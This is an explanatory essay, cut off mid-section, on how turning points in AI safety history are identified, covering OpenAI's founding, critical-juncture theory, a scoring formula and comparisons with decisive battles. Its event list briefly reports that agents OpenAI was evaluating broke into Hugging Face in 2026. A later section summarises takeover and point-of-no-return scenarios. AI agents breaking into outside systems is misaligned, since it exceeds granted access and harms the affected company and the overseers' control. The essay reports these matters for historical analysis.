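# Turning points in the history of AI safety: how they are identified and how the claims go wrong

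## What a turning-point claim says, and which events are proposed

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially highly capable ones. In 2000 it consisted of one small institute and some speculative essays. It now includes university centres, teams inside AI companies, charitable funders and government bodies. People who write its history, many of whom took part in it, often say that a single event, such as a book, a grant or the founding of a company, changed its course. This is a causal claim about a single case, and nobody can rerun history without the event to test it.

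Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. But *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of some particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Older texts often treat "alignment" and "safety" as synonyms. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and "capabilities research" makes them able to do more. The distinction between alignment and capabilities matters most here, because critics often complain that work meant to advance alignment advanced capabilities instead.

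A turning point is an event or short period that lastingly changed the direction of later events. Calling something a turning point therefore requires showing that it caused the change, whereas a chronology can start a new period at any date after which things looked different. It is easy to confuse a change that followed an event with one that the event caused. The overview of Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* says that ChatGPT triggered an arms race among AI companies, while the entry for 2023 calls it only "a likely trigger".

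### One claim taken apart

One turning-point claim is that AI safety went wrong in December 2015, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI. The company began as a non-profit with the stated goal of advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" (OpenAI, 2015). Its founders also said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society if it were built or used wrongly, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research*.

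The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* is an early and unusually explicit version of the accusation. It was written in 2017, just after the charitable funder Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million. The accusation has four parts: an event, an outcome, a causal link between them, and an alternative history that mostly goes unstated.

OpenAI's founding is a less definite event than its date suggests. It involved both starting a well-funded rival to DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, and promising to publish the results. A critic might object to only one of these. The amount of funding is also uncertain. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported an investment of $1 billion, but *What just happened*, Richard Ngo's retrospective on the past decade of alignment work, cites a TechCrunch report that donors gave only $133 million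 of it. The founding text also exists in two versions. In the copy posted for the Future of Life Institute on the day of the launch, in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the founders want AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's own site lacks the word "safely", which makes it harder to determine how much openness the founders had in mind.

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* describes two causal paths to harm. Which one applies depends on whether the laboratories' work is relevant to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field.

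DeepMind had a comfortable lead, so it could stop and check its work if it came near something dangerous. A credible competitor would take that slack away. Each team would fear that the other will release an unsafe system first, which would give both a reason to skip precautions. Alignment is probably harder than capabilities, so rushing would harm alignment work more. Published results would then attract more competitors, some of whom may care less about safety.

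If the work has little to do with superintelligence, OpenAI does harm by absorbing resources that other groups could have used. Open Philanthropy's grant was larger than its recent grants to four safety organisations combined, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the small institute from 2000 under a later name. The grant also bought a board seat, which would take up the time of Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky. Newcomers who had heard about AI safety would find OpenAI before they found anyone working on the long-run problem.

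In 2017 the author thought the diversion of money and attention was the more likely of these harms. Ngo, writing years later, accuses the field of having pushed capabilities forward, which is much closer to the race story. So two people can agree that founding OpenAI was the mistake but disagree about how it caused harm, and their theories call for different evidence. We should expect signs that DeepMind hurried if there was a race, and signs that donors and recruits would otherwise have gone elsewhere if there was a diversion.

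That "otherwise" is the fourth part. It is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if some event had been absent or different. Every turning-point claim contains one, usually unstated. The 2017 essay implies a world in which DeepMind keeps its lead and uses it with care. It is just as easy to imagine that some other billionaire would have funded a competitor two years later with no interest in safety, or that the same founders would have opened a laboratory that kept its results secret. OpenAI's founding may have been harmless or even fortunate if a careless competitor was coming anyway, but a disaster if DeepMind would have stayed alone in front. A commenter on *What just happened* pressed Ngo on this point, asking how the balance of alignment and capabilities would look if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research.

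### The events that people propose

The usual candidates run from 2010 to 2026. Their effects are in dispute, but the events themselves are not.

- 2010: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, at an event that Thiel and the institute hosted together.
- 2014: The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines might come to surpass human intelligence and why people would find them hard to control.
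- January 2015: A conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, which over 8,000 people signed, according to Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*.
- December 2015: Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI.
- From 2017: Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Paul Christiano among them, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers that people rate more highly.
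- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on its GPT-3.5 model.
- March and May 2023: The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the Center for AI Safety followed with a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- November 2023: The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration.
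- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days.
- July to September 2026: Agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later paused training of its latest models, according to OpenAI's incident report of August and the Associated Press in September.

These events are connected. On Ngo's account, the reception of *Superintelligence* among prestigious people changed Karnofsky's mind about AI risk. Karnofsky then began funding the field, and two years later his organisation made its grant to OpenAI. Musk and Altman had launched OpenAI in response to worries that the book and the conferences had spread. Someone who names 2014 and someone who names 2015 may therefore agree on how the events led to one another and differ only in which one they call the turning point. Ngo declines to pick one.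 He blames what he sees as a recurring pattern of mistakes, such as treating an outcome as so inevitable that one's own contribution to it hardly counts. If he is right, removing any single event might have changed little.

### Turning point for which outcome?

A claim that an event "changed AI safety" is incomplete unless it specifies what changed. The event could have affected at least four things: the size of the field, what its members think and work on, its influence on governments, and how fast AI capabilities advance. An event can greatly affect one of these and barely affect another.

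If a turning point is a change in the field's size, meaning its people, organisations and money, the natural candidates are the events of 2014 and 2015. Belfield calls the Puerto Rico conference a landmark. Burden et al. date the start of the field's modern era to shortly after *Superintelligence*, though they say only that the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding, and they give equal weight to advances in machine learning that were already under way. OpenAI's founding also looks like a gain by this measure. Belfield's survey of what the AI community's activism had achieved lists the company among the research groups that the community set up to understand and shape AI's effects on society.

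One of the best candidates for a turning point in the field's ideas, the move from theory towards experiments, is missing from the list. Before 2014 most of the work was theoretical, and much of it treated a future AI as an ideal agent maximising some quantity. Burden et al. attribute the change largely to deep learning, the method of training large, many-layered neural networks that took off in 2012, because it showed researchers what advanced AI might look like. Deep learning came from outside AI safety. Ngo offers a different cause, the distribution of money. By his figures, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million in 2017 to MIRI, which worked on theory, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI. He thinks these proportions shaped what people now mean by "alignment". The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different dates for the turning point and different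 people responsible for it.

The turning point in political influence can be dated to 2015 or 2023, depending partly on whether one looks at the terms governments use to discuss AI or the institutions they create. Belfield argues that activism in 2015 helped to set the terms in which governments later discussed AI, and he counts contributions from the AI community to more than 30 national and international strategies. Timelines Wiki dates serious government involvement only to 2023, the year of the summit, an American executive order and the first government safety institutes.

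Critics of OpenAI usually care about its effect on the pace of capabilities, and causal claims about that effect most easily turn into verdicts on whether the company did good or harm. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) argues that OpenAI had on balance reduced the risk of catastrophe, mainly because it released products that were useful and visibly fallible, which gave the public something concrete to argue about. A person could accept that argument and also believe that OpenAI sped up capabilities. The remaining disagreement would be about how much lost time the gain in public understanding was worth, which causal evidence could not settle.

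Two existing chronologies show how much the choice of turning points depends on the outcome being tracked. Burden et al. divide the field's history at about 2000 and again just after *Superintelligence*. Timelines Wiki puts its recent boundaries at the start of 2013 and in late 2022. Neither has a break at December 2015, when OpenAI was founded. Both follow the growth and mainstreaming of the field, and for that purpose OpenAI was one new organisation among several. Its founding may still have mattered for capabilities, which neither chronology was meant to track.

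### Why people make these claims

Assigning blame is the most visible motive for naming turning points. Ngo writes that people in the field sense that something went wrong but do not know whom to hold responsible, beyond Altman and sometimes Musk. He wants the leaders of the alignment community and their funders to share the blame. But a group can be to blame for a result that would have happened without it. If two groups each push towards a bad result, and either alone would have been enough, removing one would not prevent it. Ngo still holds both responsible. That is a defensible moral view, but someone who holds it cannot infer from a group's guilt that its absence would have made a difference. Credit works the same way, and the achievements Belfield lists might have happened anyway.

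Another motive for naming turning points is to guide donations. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* closes by addressing people who want to use their money to better the world, and its practical lesson is that donors should be wary of paying for a seat at a capabilities laboratory. The strength of that lesson depends on how much the $30 million donation to OpenAI mattered. It was 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but Ngo puts it at over 20 per cent of all the charitable funding OpenAI ever received. A contribution that looks marginal when it is made can therefore look substantial ten years later.

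People also use history to choose a strategy. In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, and at first withheld the full version. When the company later retold that episode, Miles Brundage, formerly its policy lead, objected in public. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025) reports his complaint that the retelling made the caution look like the product of outdated assumptions. He thought it also set up a burden of proof for later models, under which a company keeps releasing them unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

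Many people who make these claims have a stake in them. Ngo now works on the kind of theoretical research that he says funders neglected, and he concedes that readers could see him as "talking my book". Belfield discloses a fellowship at one of the centres on his list. These interests are reasons to want evidence that does not rest on the claimants' own judgement, though they do not refute the claims.

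Some of that evidence comes from outside the field. Historians and social scientists have developed criteria for what counts as a turning point, and military historians have long argued over which battles were decisive. Psychologists have measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement of its causes. Other evidence comes from the episodes themselves: letters, emails and forecasts that people wrote before they knew the result, participants' later recollections, estimates of what would have happened otherwise, and figures on funding, research or public attention from before and after an event.

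## Definitions and tests from history and social science

A turning point has to change the direction of events lastingly, so nobody can identify one on the day it happens. The sociologist Andrew Abbott made this argument in a 1997 essay, later a chapter of *Time Matters* (2001). He described social life as a set of trajectories, which are courses with enough inertia to keep their direction through many small disturbances. At a turning point, a person or an institution leaves one trajectory for another. *Conceptualizing Turning Points in Socio-economic Trajectories* (Legewie and Tucci, 2019) summarises his view that observers can recognise a turning point only once enough time has passed to show that a new trajectory has begun. In support, Abbott argued that if the past and the present were enough to identify a turning point, somebody could write a program that found turning points in share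 prices and beat the stock market.

Announcements of a new era are often wrong. *Turning points*, a 2008 post on the blog Understanding Society, gives the example of South Vietnam in 1967, when Nguyen Van Thieu took office amid talk of a new era, but the old policies continued and the country kept moving towards defeat. Writing during the financial crisis, the post's author declined to say whether it was a turning point for the American economy, because that could be known only from later history.

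Scholars of political institutions give similar advice. Fioretos's 2023 review of the book *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* reports two warnings from its contributors. Taylor Boas thinks nobody can fully evaluate a claim about the recent past until considerable time has passed, and Timothy Scully expects impatient researchers to find false positives. OpenAI was founded almost eleven years ago, which is long enough to see what followed. The events of 2023 are harder to judge, and those of summer 2026 are only candidates for turning points.

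### What people notice, and what they could have known

A turning point can lead to disorder. *A Life History and Mixed Methods approach to examining Turning Points* (O'Carroll and Gray, 2010) lists four kinds of turning point that Abbott distinguished. A person may move from one stable course to another, from a disordered period to a stable course, or from a stable course into disorder. In the fourth kind, the result depends on the order of events during the turning point. Claims about AI safety nearly always assume two stable courses, such as theory before and experiments after. But a field that lost its shared strategy and settled on no other would also have passed a turning point.

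Abbott also proposed a formal criterion, which is to plot the relevant quantity over time and look for a maximum or minimum. Legewie and Tucci object that a peak may belong to a recurring cycle, and that some profound changes, such as a change of occupation, produce no peak or trough. Both objections apply to AI safety. Its funding could rise and fall with the fortunes of a few rich donors while the field's direction stayed the same. The field could also move from theory to experiments without changing the trend in the total number of researchers.

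Another of his observations is a reason to be cautious about participants' histories. According to O'Carroll and Gray, he thought that people experience the regular stretches of their lives as less important than the breaks between them, although the regular stretches are easier to explain causally. Someone who lived through the growth of AI safety will probably remember the conferences, quarrels and launches better than the years of steady hiring. A question such as "When did AI safety go wrong?" can make this worse by priming the answer. For that reason, Legewie and Tucci avoided asking their interviewees whether they had experienced any turning points.

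The philosopher Arthur Danto explained in the 1960s why later knowledge matters so much to historical description. He called a sentence "narrative" if it describes one event by referring to a later one. For example, "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618, because nobody knew how long the war would last. Danto imagined a chronicler who records everything the moment it happens, including people's thoughts. Even this chronicle would not contain the sentence about 1618. "In December 2015 Altman, Musk and others founded the company that would release ChatGPT" is also a narrative sentence, and no witness to the founding could have known it was true.

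People living through a turning point can still guess that it is one. *The turning points of history* begins with the historian Richard Tawney, who wrote in 1921 of a nation that had stumbled upon one of history's turning points. The article argues that we now know he was right, but that he had no way of being sure. The records of 2015 are therefore only weak evidence for or against a turning point, even if someone confidently predicted one or nobody mentioned it. Records from the time are more useful for showing which options people thought they had. Reading them with the outcome in mind risks hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable a known outcome was.

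### Contingency as the mark of a critical juncture

Waiting until a new course is visible shows that something changed, but not that the event caused the change. Political scientists have tried to solve this problem by looking for "critical junctures", periods when events could have gone differently.

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. Institutions usually constrain the people in them. During a juncture the constraints loosen, so influential people have more options and their choices matter more. Afterwards the constraints tighten again around whatever they chose, and each further step makes it harder to go back, which political scientists call path dependence. Contingency, or how easily things could have gone another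 way, is central to this definition.

Their example is Germany in January 1933, when choices made within a month led to a regime that lasted twelve years. The historian Henry Turner reconstructed that month day by day. He thought that a return to full democracy was no longer possible by then, but that a military regime was. The army could have controlled the streets, many officers disliked Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. About a dozen men had the power to decide. Turner concluded from the documents that they were free to follow their own inclinations and that powerful interests behind the scenes had not forced them to act as they did.

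Capoccia and Kelemen also describe a famous event that fails their test. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts, and that it overrides conflicting national law. The European Union's later legal order depended on both doctrines. But the court had wanted more power all along and had a steady supply of cases, so it could well have issued the same rulings a few years later. National courts and governments also did not all accept the doctrines until 1979. The more critical moment came earlier, during the negotiation of the Treaty of Rome, when a low-level German customs official suggested a clause that let national courts refer questions to the European court. The governments did not foresee the clause's effect, and it supplied the cases on which the court built its authority.

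This comparison is useful for judging disputed steps in AI. The court's rulings were indispensable, but it mattered little when they came. If several companies had a lasting motive to develop RLHF and would soon have had another chance to do so, the 2017 work may also have been indispensable without being a moment of choice.

The definition also excludes slow accumulation. A cause that builds up for years and then crosses a threshold can produce sudden change, but Capoccia and Kelemen call this a tipping point. The probability of the outcome rises throughout the buildup, so no short period offers an unusual chance to change it. Ngo's account of AI safety describes a recurring pattern of mistakes, which resembles slow accumulation more than it resembles January 1933.

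### Does a juncture have to change anything?

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a critical juncture can end without change, as when people seriously consider a different course and narrowly reject it. They call such cases near misses, and they think historians who ignore them bias their own evidence. For example, someone who studied only the democracies that collapsed between the wars would not learn which decisions saved the others.

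Other scholars define critical junctures by their results. *Introduction to Symposium on Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (2017) describes them as major episodes of institutional innovation that leave an enduring legacy. As Fioretos reads it, the later book also holds that a juncture is critical only if it leaves a lasting legacy of change.

Whether Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 was a critical juncture depends on the definition and on the outcome being studied. If the outcome is who ran the company, the episode looks like a near miss. Capoccia and Kelemen would still call it a critical juncture, but people who require a legacy would not. It might meet both definitions for another outcome, such as how much power the board had afterwards. In this report, a turning point requires lasting change, so near misses do not qualify, but they are useful evidence about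 turning points because they show how much room for choice there was.

### Measuring how critical a juncture was

Two historians may each make a good case for a different date. To compare such cases Capoccia and Kelemen propose a score with two ingredients. The probability jump is the rise in the probability of the outcome from its lowest point, just before or during the juncture, to its level afterwards. It counts for more if the final probability is close to 1. Temporal leverage is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome, divided by the length of the juncture. Together they give:

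C = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability after the juncture. T₀ is the length of the juncture, T₁ is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm.

In a hypothetical example, a charitable funder can afford only one of two AI safety research programmes, one theoretical and one experimental. The outcome of interest is that most people in the field do experiments ten years later. The funder's director takes six months to decide. The probability of the outcome is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.3 halfway through, when she has almost settled on theory. She then changes her mind and funds the experimental programme, and the probability rises to 0.8.

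The probability jump is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Dividing by 1 − ln 0.8, which is 1.22, gives 0.41. Ten years divided by half a year is 20, and the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0. The score is 0.41 × 3.0, or about 1.22.

Suppose a rival historian prefers a later event. In the ninth year, a two-month review of hiring at the main universities raised the probability of the outcome from 0.9 to 0.95, and the outcome followed a year later. The same calculation gives about 0.09 for the review. The review was closer to the outcome and may have felt more decisive to the people involved, but it could raise the probability only a little because the probability was already 0.9.

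The formula counts near misses, as its inventors intended. Suppose most of the field already did experiments, and the chance of this continuing was 0.8 before the deliberations, 0.3 in the middle and 0.8 at the end. The score is again 1.22, although comparing before and after would show no change.

Small disagreements about the inputs change the score a good deal. If the director had never leaned so far towards theory, and the low point was 0.6, the score drops to 0.49. If a critic dates the juncture from the day the funder first had money to give, two years before the decision took effect, the score drops from 1.22 to 0.66. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to show what people are already arguing about when they defend rival dates. They do not want historians to calculate scores for real cases, where precise probabilities are guesswork. I would add that the score here depends most on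 the low point, the number for which historians have the least evidence.

 

Temporal leverage also explains why recent events are hard to rank. If a juncture lasted longer than the time since it ended, T₁ / T₀ is below 1 and its logarithm is negative. A crisis that ran from July to September 2026 therefore cannot score above zero for any outcome observable by early October.

### Contingent and important

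This formula combines into one score two properties that García-Montoya and Mahoney separate in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (2019). They define a critical event as one that was both contingent and causally important for a particular outcome in a particular case. Their longer article, *Critical Event Analysis in Case Study Research* (2023), gives guidelines for judging each property.

An event is contingent if a well-specified set of expectations did not predict it. Its degree of contingency is the share of the many ways the world could have gone in which the event does not happen. Its causal importance depends on how far it was necessary and how far it was sufficient for the outcome. To judge necessity, the historian varies the event, holds everything else constant, and asks how much of history would have to be rewritten to get the outcome without it. To judge sufficiency, the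 historian keeps the event and asks how much the circumstances would have to change to prevent the outcome. A critical event must score well above 50 per cent on at least one of these, and well above zero on both.

The funder's choice counts as a critical event under this scheme if we simplify the method to counting imagined worlds. We start with 100 worlds as they stood before the director decided. In 40 she funds experiments, and experimenters come to dominate the field in 32 of those. In the other 60 she funds theory, and experimenters dominate in only 18. The grant to experiments has a contingency of 60 per cent, because she doesn't make it in 60 of the 100 worlds. Its sufficiency is 80 per cent (32 of 40). Its necessity is 70 per cent, because experimenters fail to dominate in 42 of the 60 worlds without the grant.

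Three variations change the verdict or put it in doubt:

| Version of the choice | Contingency | Sufficiency | Necessity | Capoccia–Kelemen score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open choice | 60% | 80% | 70% | 1.22 |
| Charter favours experiments | 5% | 80% | 70% | 0.06 |
| Experiments would win anyway | 60% | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| Second funder likely to step in | 60% | 80% | 25% | 0.12 |

Suppose first that the funder's charter nearly obliges the director to pay for experiments, so that she does so in 95 of 100 worlds. The grant is as important as before, since the field would probably look different without it. But it was not contingent, because anyone who had read the charter would have expected both the grant and its result. A historian should therefore explain the result by the charter. García-Montoya and Mahoney make the general argument that, logically, an important cause of a surprising outcome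 must itself have been surprising.

Next, suppose that cheap computing has made experiments so attractive that they dominate in 97 of 100 worlds whichever programme she funds. Her choice is as contingent as in the original example, and historians could tell an exciting story about her change of mind, but it makes no difference to the outcome. High sufficiency is misleading here because almost anything looks sufficient for an outcome that would almost certainly have happened anyway. Requiring necessity to be well above zero excludes such cases.

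In the last row, a second funder would probably have paid for the experiments without the grant, so they dominate in 80 per cent of worlds with the grant and 75 per cent without it. The grant added only five percentage points, and its Capoccia–Kelemen score is a tenth of the original. A lenient reader could still call it a critical event, because its sufficiency is well above 50 per cent and its necessity, at 25 per cent, is arguably well above zero. Many arguments about AI safety involve a likely substitute, so a historian who uses these thresholds should also state how much the event changed the probability of the outcome.

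Contingency also depends on whose expectations one uses. The founding of OpenAI was a surprise to someone who expected DeepMind to stay alone in the lead, but it came at roughly the expected time for someone who thought a billionaire would finance a competitor sooner or later. These two people could agree on what every document from 2015 shows and still disagree about whether the event was contingent. Fioretos reports a related complaint from the political scientist David Waldner, who wants researchers to identify causes more precisely instead of appealing to contingency when a cause works in some cases and fails in others. The complaint is fair if "contingent" only means that nobody has found the explanation yet. García-Montoya and Mahoney require researchers to state their expectations openly, which at least lets critics dispute them.

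They also stress that most explanations don't need a critical event. Many small, unexceptional causes can push in the same direction until they produce a surprising result. Historians have to compare any proposed turning point in AI safety with a gradual explanation of this kind.

### What opened the choice, and what settled it

People who name different events as the turning point sometimes have different causal roles in mind. Soifer (2010), in *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, from productive conditions, which produce a particular result while those constraints are loose. The result lasts only if something reinforces it after the constraints tighten again.

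In the funder's case, suppose that old commitments had tied up the whole budget until they expired that spring. Their expiry was the permissive condition, and the productive condition was an adviser's memo that persuaded the director to choose experiments. The memo would have changed nothing if the commitments had continued, and without it the director would probably have spent the freed money on theory. The field also had to keep the new direction afterwards, for instance because the experimenters trained students who did experiments.

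Ngo's history of AI safety divides in the same way. In his account, the reception of *Superintelligence* (2014) made money available but didn't determine how it would be spent, and Open Philanthropy's allocation of the money in 2017 then pushed the field towards experiments. The counterfactual depends on which year is called the turning point. Without the book, there might have been little money to allocate, whereas a different allocation in 2017 would have sent the same money elsewhere.

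### How far back should the search go?

Every permissive condition has causes of its own. If the book made the grants possible, something earlier made the book possible, so the search for the real turning point can go back indefinitely. Political scientists call this the problem of infinite regress.

Zack Davis, who writes about AI risk, took counterfactual reasoning to its conclusion in an April Fool's post. Many people think things went wrong when OpenAI was founded, but Davis argues that anyone interested in counterfactual effects should look earlier. George Eliot in 1879, Alan Turing in 1951 and Marvin Minsky in 1960 all foresaw machines taking control, so he suggests that perhaps they should have started the preparations. Or perhaps the ancient Greeks are to blame for failing to discover evolution and breed cleverer descendants. He concludes that the evolution of humans was bad for human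 values, because opposable thumbs let humans develop technology at a lower level of intelligence than a species of crows or octopuses would have needed, and a cleverer species might have had a better chance of solving alignment.

The joke works because each step uses the same reasoning as the serious claim about 2015. If being necessary were enough, human evolution would be a better candidate than OpenAI, since there could have been no AI safety field without humans. The tests above exclude evolution, first because nobody chose it, and Capoccia and Kelemen define junctures by the effect of people's choices. It was also nowhere near sufficient for any particular failure in the 2010s. Even if it raised the probability of that failure from zero to one in a thousand, and its effects lasted a million times as long as the event itself, its score would be only about 0.002. Capoccia and Kelemen took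 the logarithm of the time ratio so that remote events with a modest effect on the probability would not score highest.

But the exclusion holds only if the outcome is defined narrowly. Suppose someone thinks that any technological species with human intelligence will almost certainly build AI it cannot control. For the outcome "humans lose control of AI", the evolution of human intelligence is then close to sufficient as well as necessary, and OpenAI's founding hardly matters. That person has no reason to look for a turning point in the 2010s. Calling 2015 a turning point implies that things could still have gone well at that time.

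According to Fioretos, the political scientist Gerardo Munck regards critical junctures as "qualitative novelties" that separate a before from an after, and so provide a "point of entry into the stream of history". A historian who follows this rule starts the story where something new in kind appeared and left a lasting legacy. Earlier causes remain in the story as antecedent conditions, the first of five steps in a template by Munck's co-editor David Collier: antecedent conditions, a cleavage or shock, the juncture, its aftermath and its legacy. For OpenAI, the growth of deep learning and the worries spread by *Superintelligence* would be antecedent conditions, and the appearance of a well-funded rival to DeepMind would be the novelty.

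This stops the regress, though partly by convention, because whether something counts as new depends on how it is described. OpenAI was new as a rival to DeepMind that promised to publish its results. But DeepMind was an earlier AI company whose founders worried about AI, and a historian interested in that novelty would start in 2010. Fioretos adds that exaggerated attention to one juncture can hide the real reasons for an outcome, so researchers should stay open to earlier junctures. A reasonable compromise is to choose the starting point according to the purpose of the inquiry. A donor who wants a lesson for future grants gains nothing from studying causes that no donor could have influenced, while a historian explaining why the field exists may have to go back well before 2010.

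### Points of no return

Some people who argue about when AI safety went wrong are really asking when it became too late to fix it. That date can be years away from the turning point.

In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters in a possible AI takeover is when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much, rather than when AI systems take control. People planning their careers often ask about the takeover date because work that produces results only after it is useless, but they could lose their influence earlier, while humans still appear to be in charge. In one of his examples, a laboratory keeps a powerful system confined, but nobody knows how to align it and other groups will soon release their own. In another, modest AI systems earn so much money that political opposition makes a slowdown impossible. In a third, AI persuasion tools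 have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take a warning seriously. The visible takeover might follow years later, or people might not notice when they lost their influence.

A turning point changes the direction of events, while a point of no return is when that change can no longer be reversed. In the example of the funder's choice, the turning point is the grant to experiments in year 0. For the next three years, a new grant could still restore the theoretical programme, because its researchers are doing other work nearby and would return. The point of no return comes in year 4. By the end of that year, the researchers have settled into other careers, and no sum the funder can offer would rebuild the group. The old theory institute closes in year 6, and newspapers report the end of an era. People remember the closure, although it changes almost nothing.

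A point of no return can occur without a turning point, because a field can stay on the same course until its last chance to change has passed. The regress also arises here. One reader replied to Kokotajlo that if nobody can align AI, the point of no return was 1837, when Charles Babbage should have kept quiet about his plans for a computing machine. The same reader then doubted that any single date was right, since many causes had contributed over a long time.

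Showing that ChatGPT's release was a turning point requires evidence that companies or governments changed direction because of it, while showing that it was a point of no return requires evidence that options available in October 2022 disappeared soon afterwards. OpenAI's pause in training its latest models in September 2026 counts against the broadest version of the point-of-no-return claim, because at least one leading company could still stop for a while. The pause is much weaker evidence about whether the whole industry could have stopped, or stayed stopped.

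## Where the comparison with decisive battles holds and where it fails

Military historians have long argued about whether a single event can settle a drawn-out struggle. Edward Creasy's *The Fifteen Decisive Battles of the World* (1851) popularized the term "decisive battle". Creasy counted a battle as decisive if the opposite result would have changed what came after. He took this test from the historian Henry Hallam, who thought that if the Franks had lost to a Muslim army at Tours in 732, world history would have been different "in all its subsequent scenes".

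Creasy applied the test more strictly than his title suggests. He ignored the number of dead and left out battles that had only local effects or only confirmed a tendency an earlier battle had started. His list therefore includes Marathon, where Athens beat a Persian army in 490 BC, but not the Greek victories over Persia at Salamis and Plataea a decade later. The Capoccia–Kelemen score treats late events in much the same way. Creasy also foresaw the regress problem. He knew that an ingenious person could make the smallest skirmish look essential to all later history, so he kept to obvious and important causes. He expected no two historians to agree on a list, and later editors did expand his. According to Spenceley's *War Classics* (2025), an 1899 edition added four battles and a 1908 edition added eight.

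His weak point was his claims about how much the battles changed. He wrote that the whole future progress of human civilisation depended on the Athenian generals' debate before Marathon. Cathal Nolan, a historian at Boston University who wrote *The Allure of Battle* (2017), accepts that Marathon was probably decisive for Athens, which might never have built its great fleet if it had lost. But he thinks it goes much too far to claim that two thousand years of Western civilisation depended on the battle.

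### Nolan's case for attrition, and his critics

Nolan argues more broadly that most major modern wars were settled by attrition, the gradual exhaustion of men, materials and the will to fight. In *Do Generals Matter?* (2019) he lists commanders who won spectacular battles and then lost the war. Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae, Napoleon won at Austerlitz, and Hitler's armies won battle after battle from 1939 to 1941. Their opponents absorbed the defeats, found allies and mobilised more people and industry. In this account, battles still matter, mostly because they change the speed of exhaustion. In Boston University's *The Allure of Battle*, Nolan said that the Second World War had several turning points and that Stalingrad accelerated attrition. A review for the Hoover Institution notes that a defeat can even help the losing country by provoking it into producing more weapons and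 recruits.

Nolan accepts that quick victory is possible "if circumstances and events work out just right", as quoted in RealClearHistory's *How Wars Are Won and Lost* (2017). His critics think such circumstances come up more often than his emphasis suggests. Peaty's *Review of The Allure of Battle* (2020) calls the argument strong but points out that Marathon deterred the Persians for ten years, and that the coalition against Napoleon might have come to terms if he had won at Waterloo.

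Even the supposed age of decisive battles is disputed. The Conversation's *Can wars no longer be won?* credits the historian Russell Weigley with the view that single battles routinely decided wars between 1631 and 1815. But Frank Hoffman, in a review for the Modern War Institute, quotes Weigley describing those years as an age of "prolonged, indecisive wars".

The disagreement narrows once we ask what the losing side could still do after the battle. One battle may decide a war if the war ends before the loser can recover. Prussia defeated Austria in six weeks in 1866, largely through its victory at Königgrätz. Such wars are rare. Peaty counts only two major wars since 1871 that were as short as their planners intended, the Six Day War of 1967 and the Gulf War of 1991, and Hoffman thinks the Gulf War accomplished less than people believed at the time.

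It also matters whether the loser can replace what it lost. Neil Faulkner writes in Military History Matters' *Review* that Rome could have endured several defeats like Cannae because it could draw on hundreds of thousands of Italians with a stake in its survival. Hannibal led mercenaries in enemy country, and one such defeat would have ended his campaign. A place can be as hard to replace as an army. In the American Civil War, the Union's capture of Vicksburg cut the Confederacy in half, and both Nolan and Peaty think it mattered more than the much larger battle at Gettysburg that same week.

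Finally, a battle decides a war only if the losing side gives up. Austria's government made peace after Königgrätz, whereas Rome's refused to after Cannae. In 1870 the Germans captured the French emperor at Sedan, but Paris held out until late January 1871. The allies had other armies to send at the time of Waterloo, so if Peaty is right about that battle, it was decisive largely because of how their governments would have reacted to a defeat.

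### Midway and the shipyards

Few events look more like a turning point than the Battle of Midway. In June 1942 a Japanese fleet with four aircraft carriers attacked Midway, an American atoll in the Pacific. American dive-bombers wrecked three of the carriers in about five minutes and the fourth later that day, while the Americans lost one carrier, the *Yorktown*. Japan had begun the day with six front-line carriers, as Dienesch notes in *Midway to Understanding* (2013).

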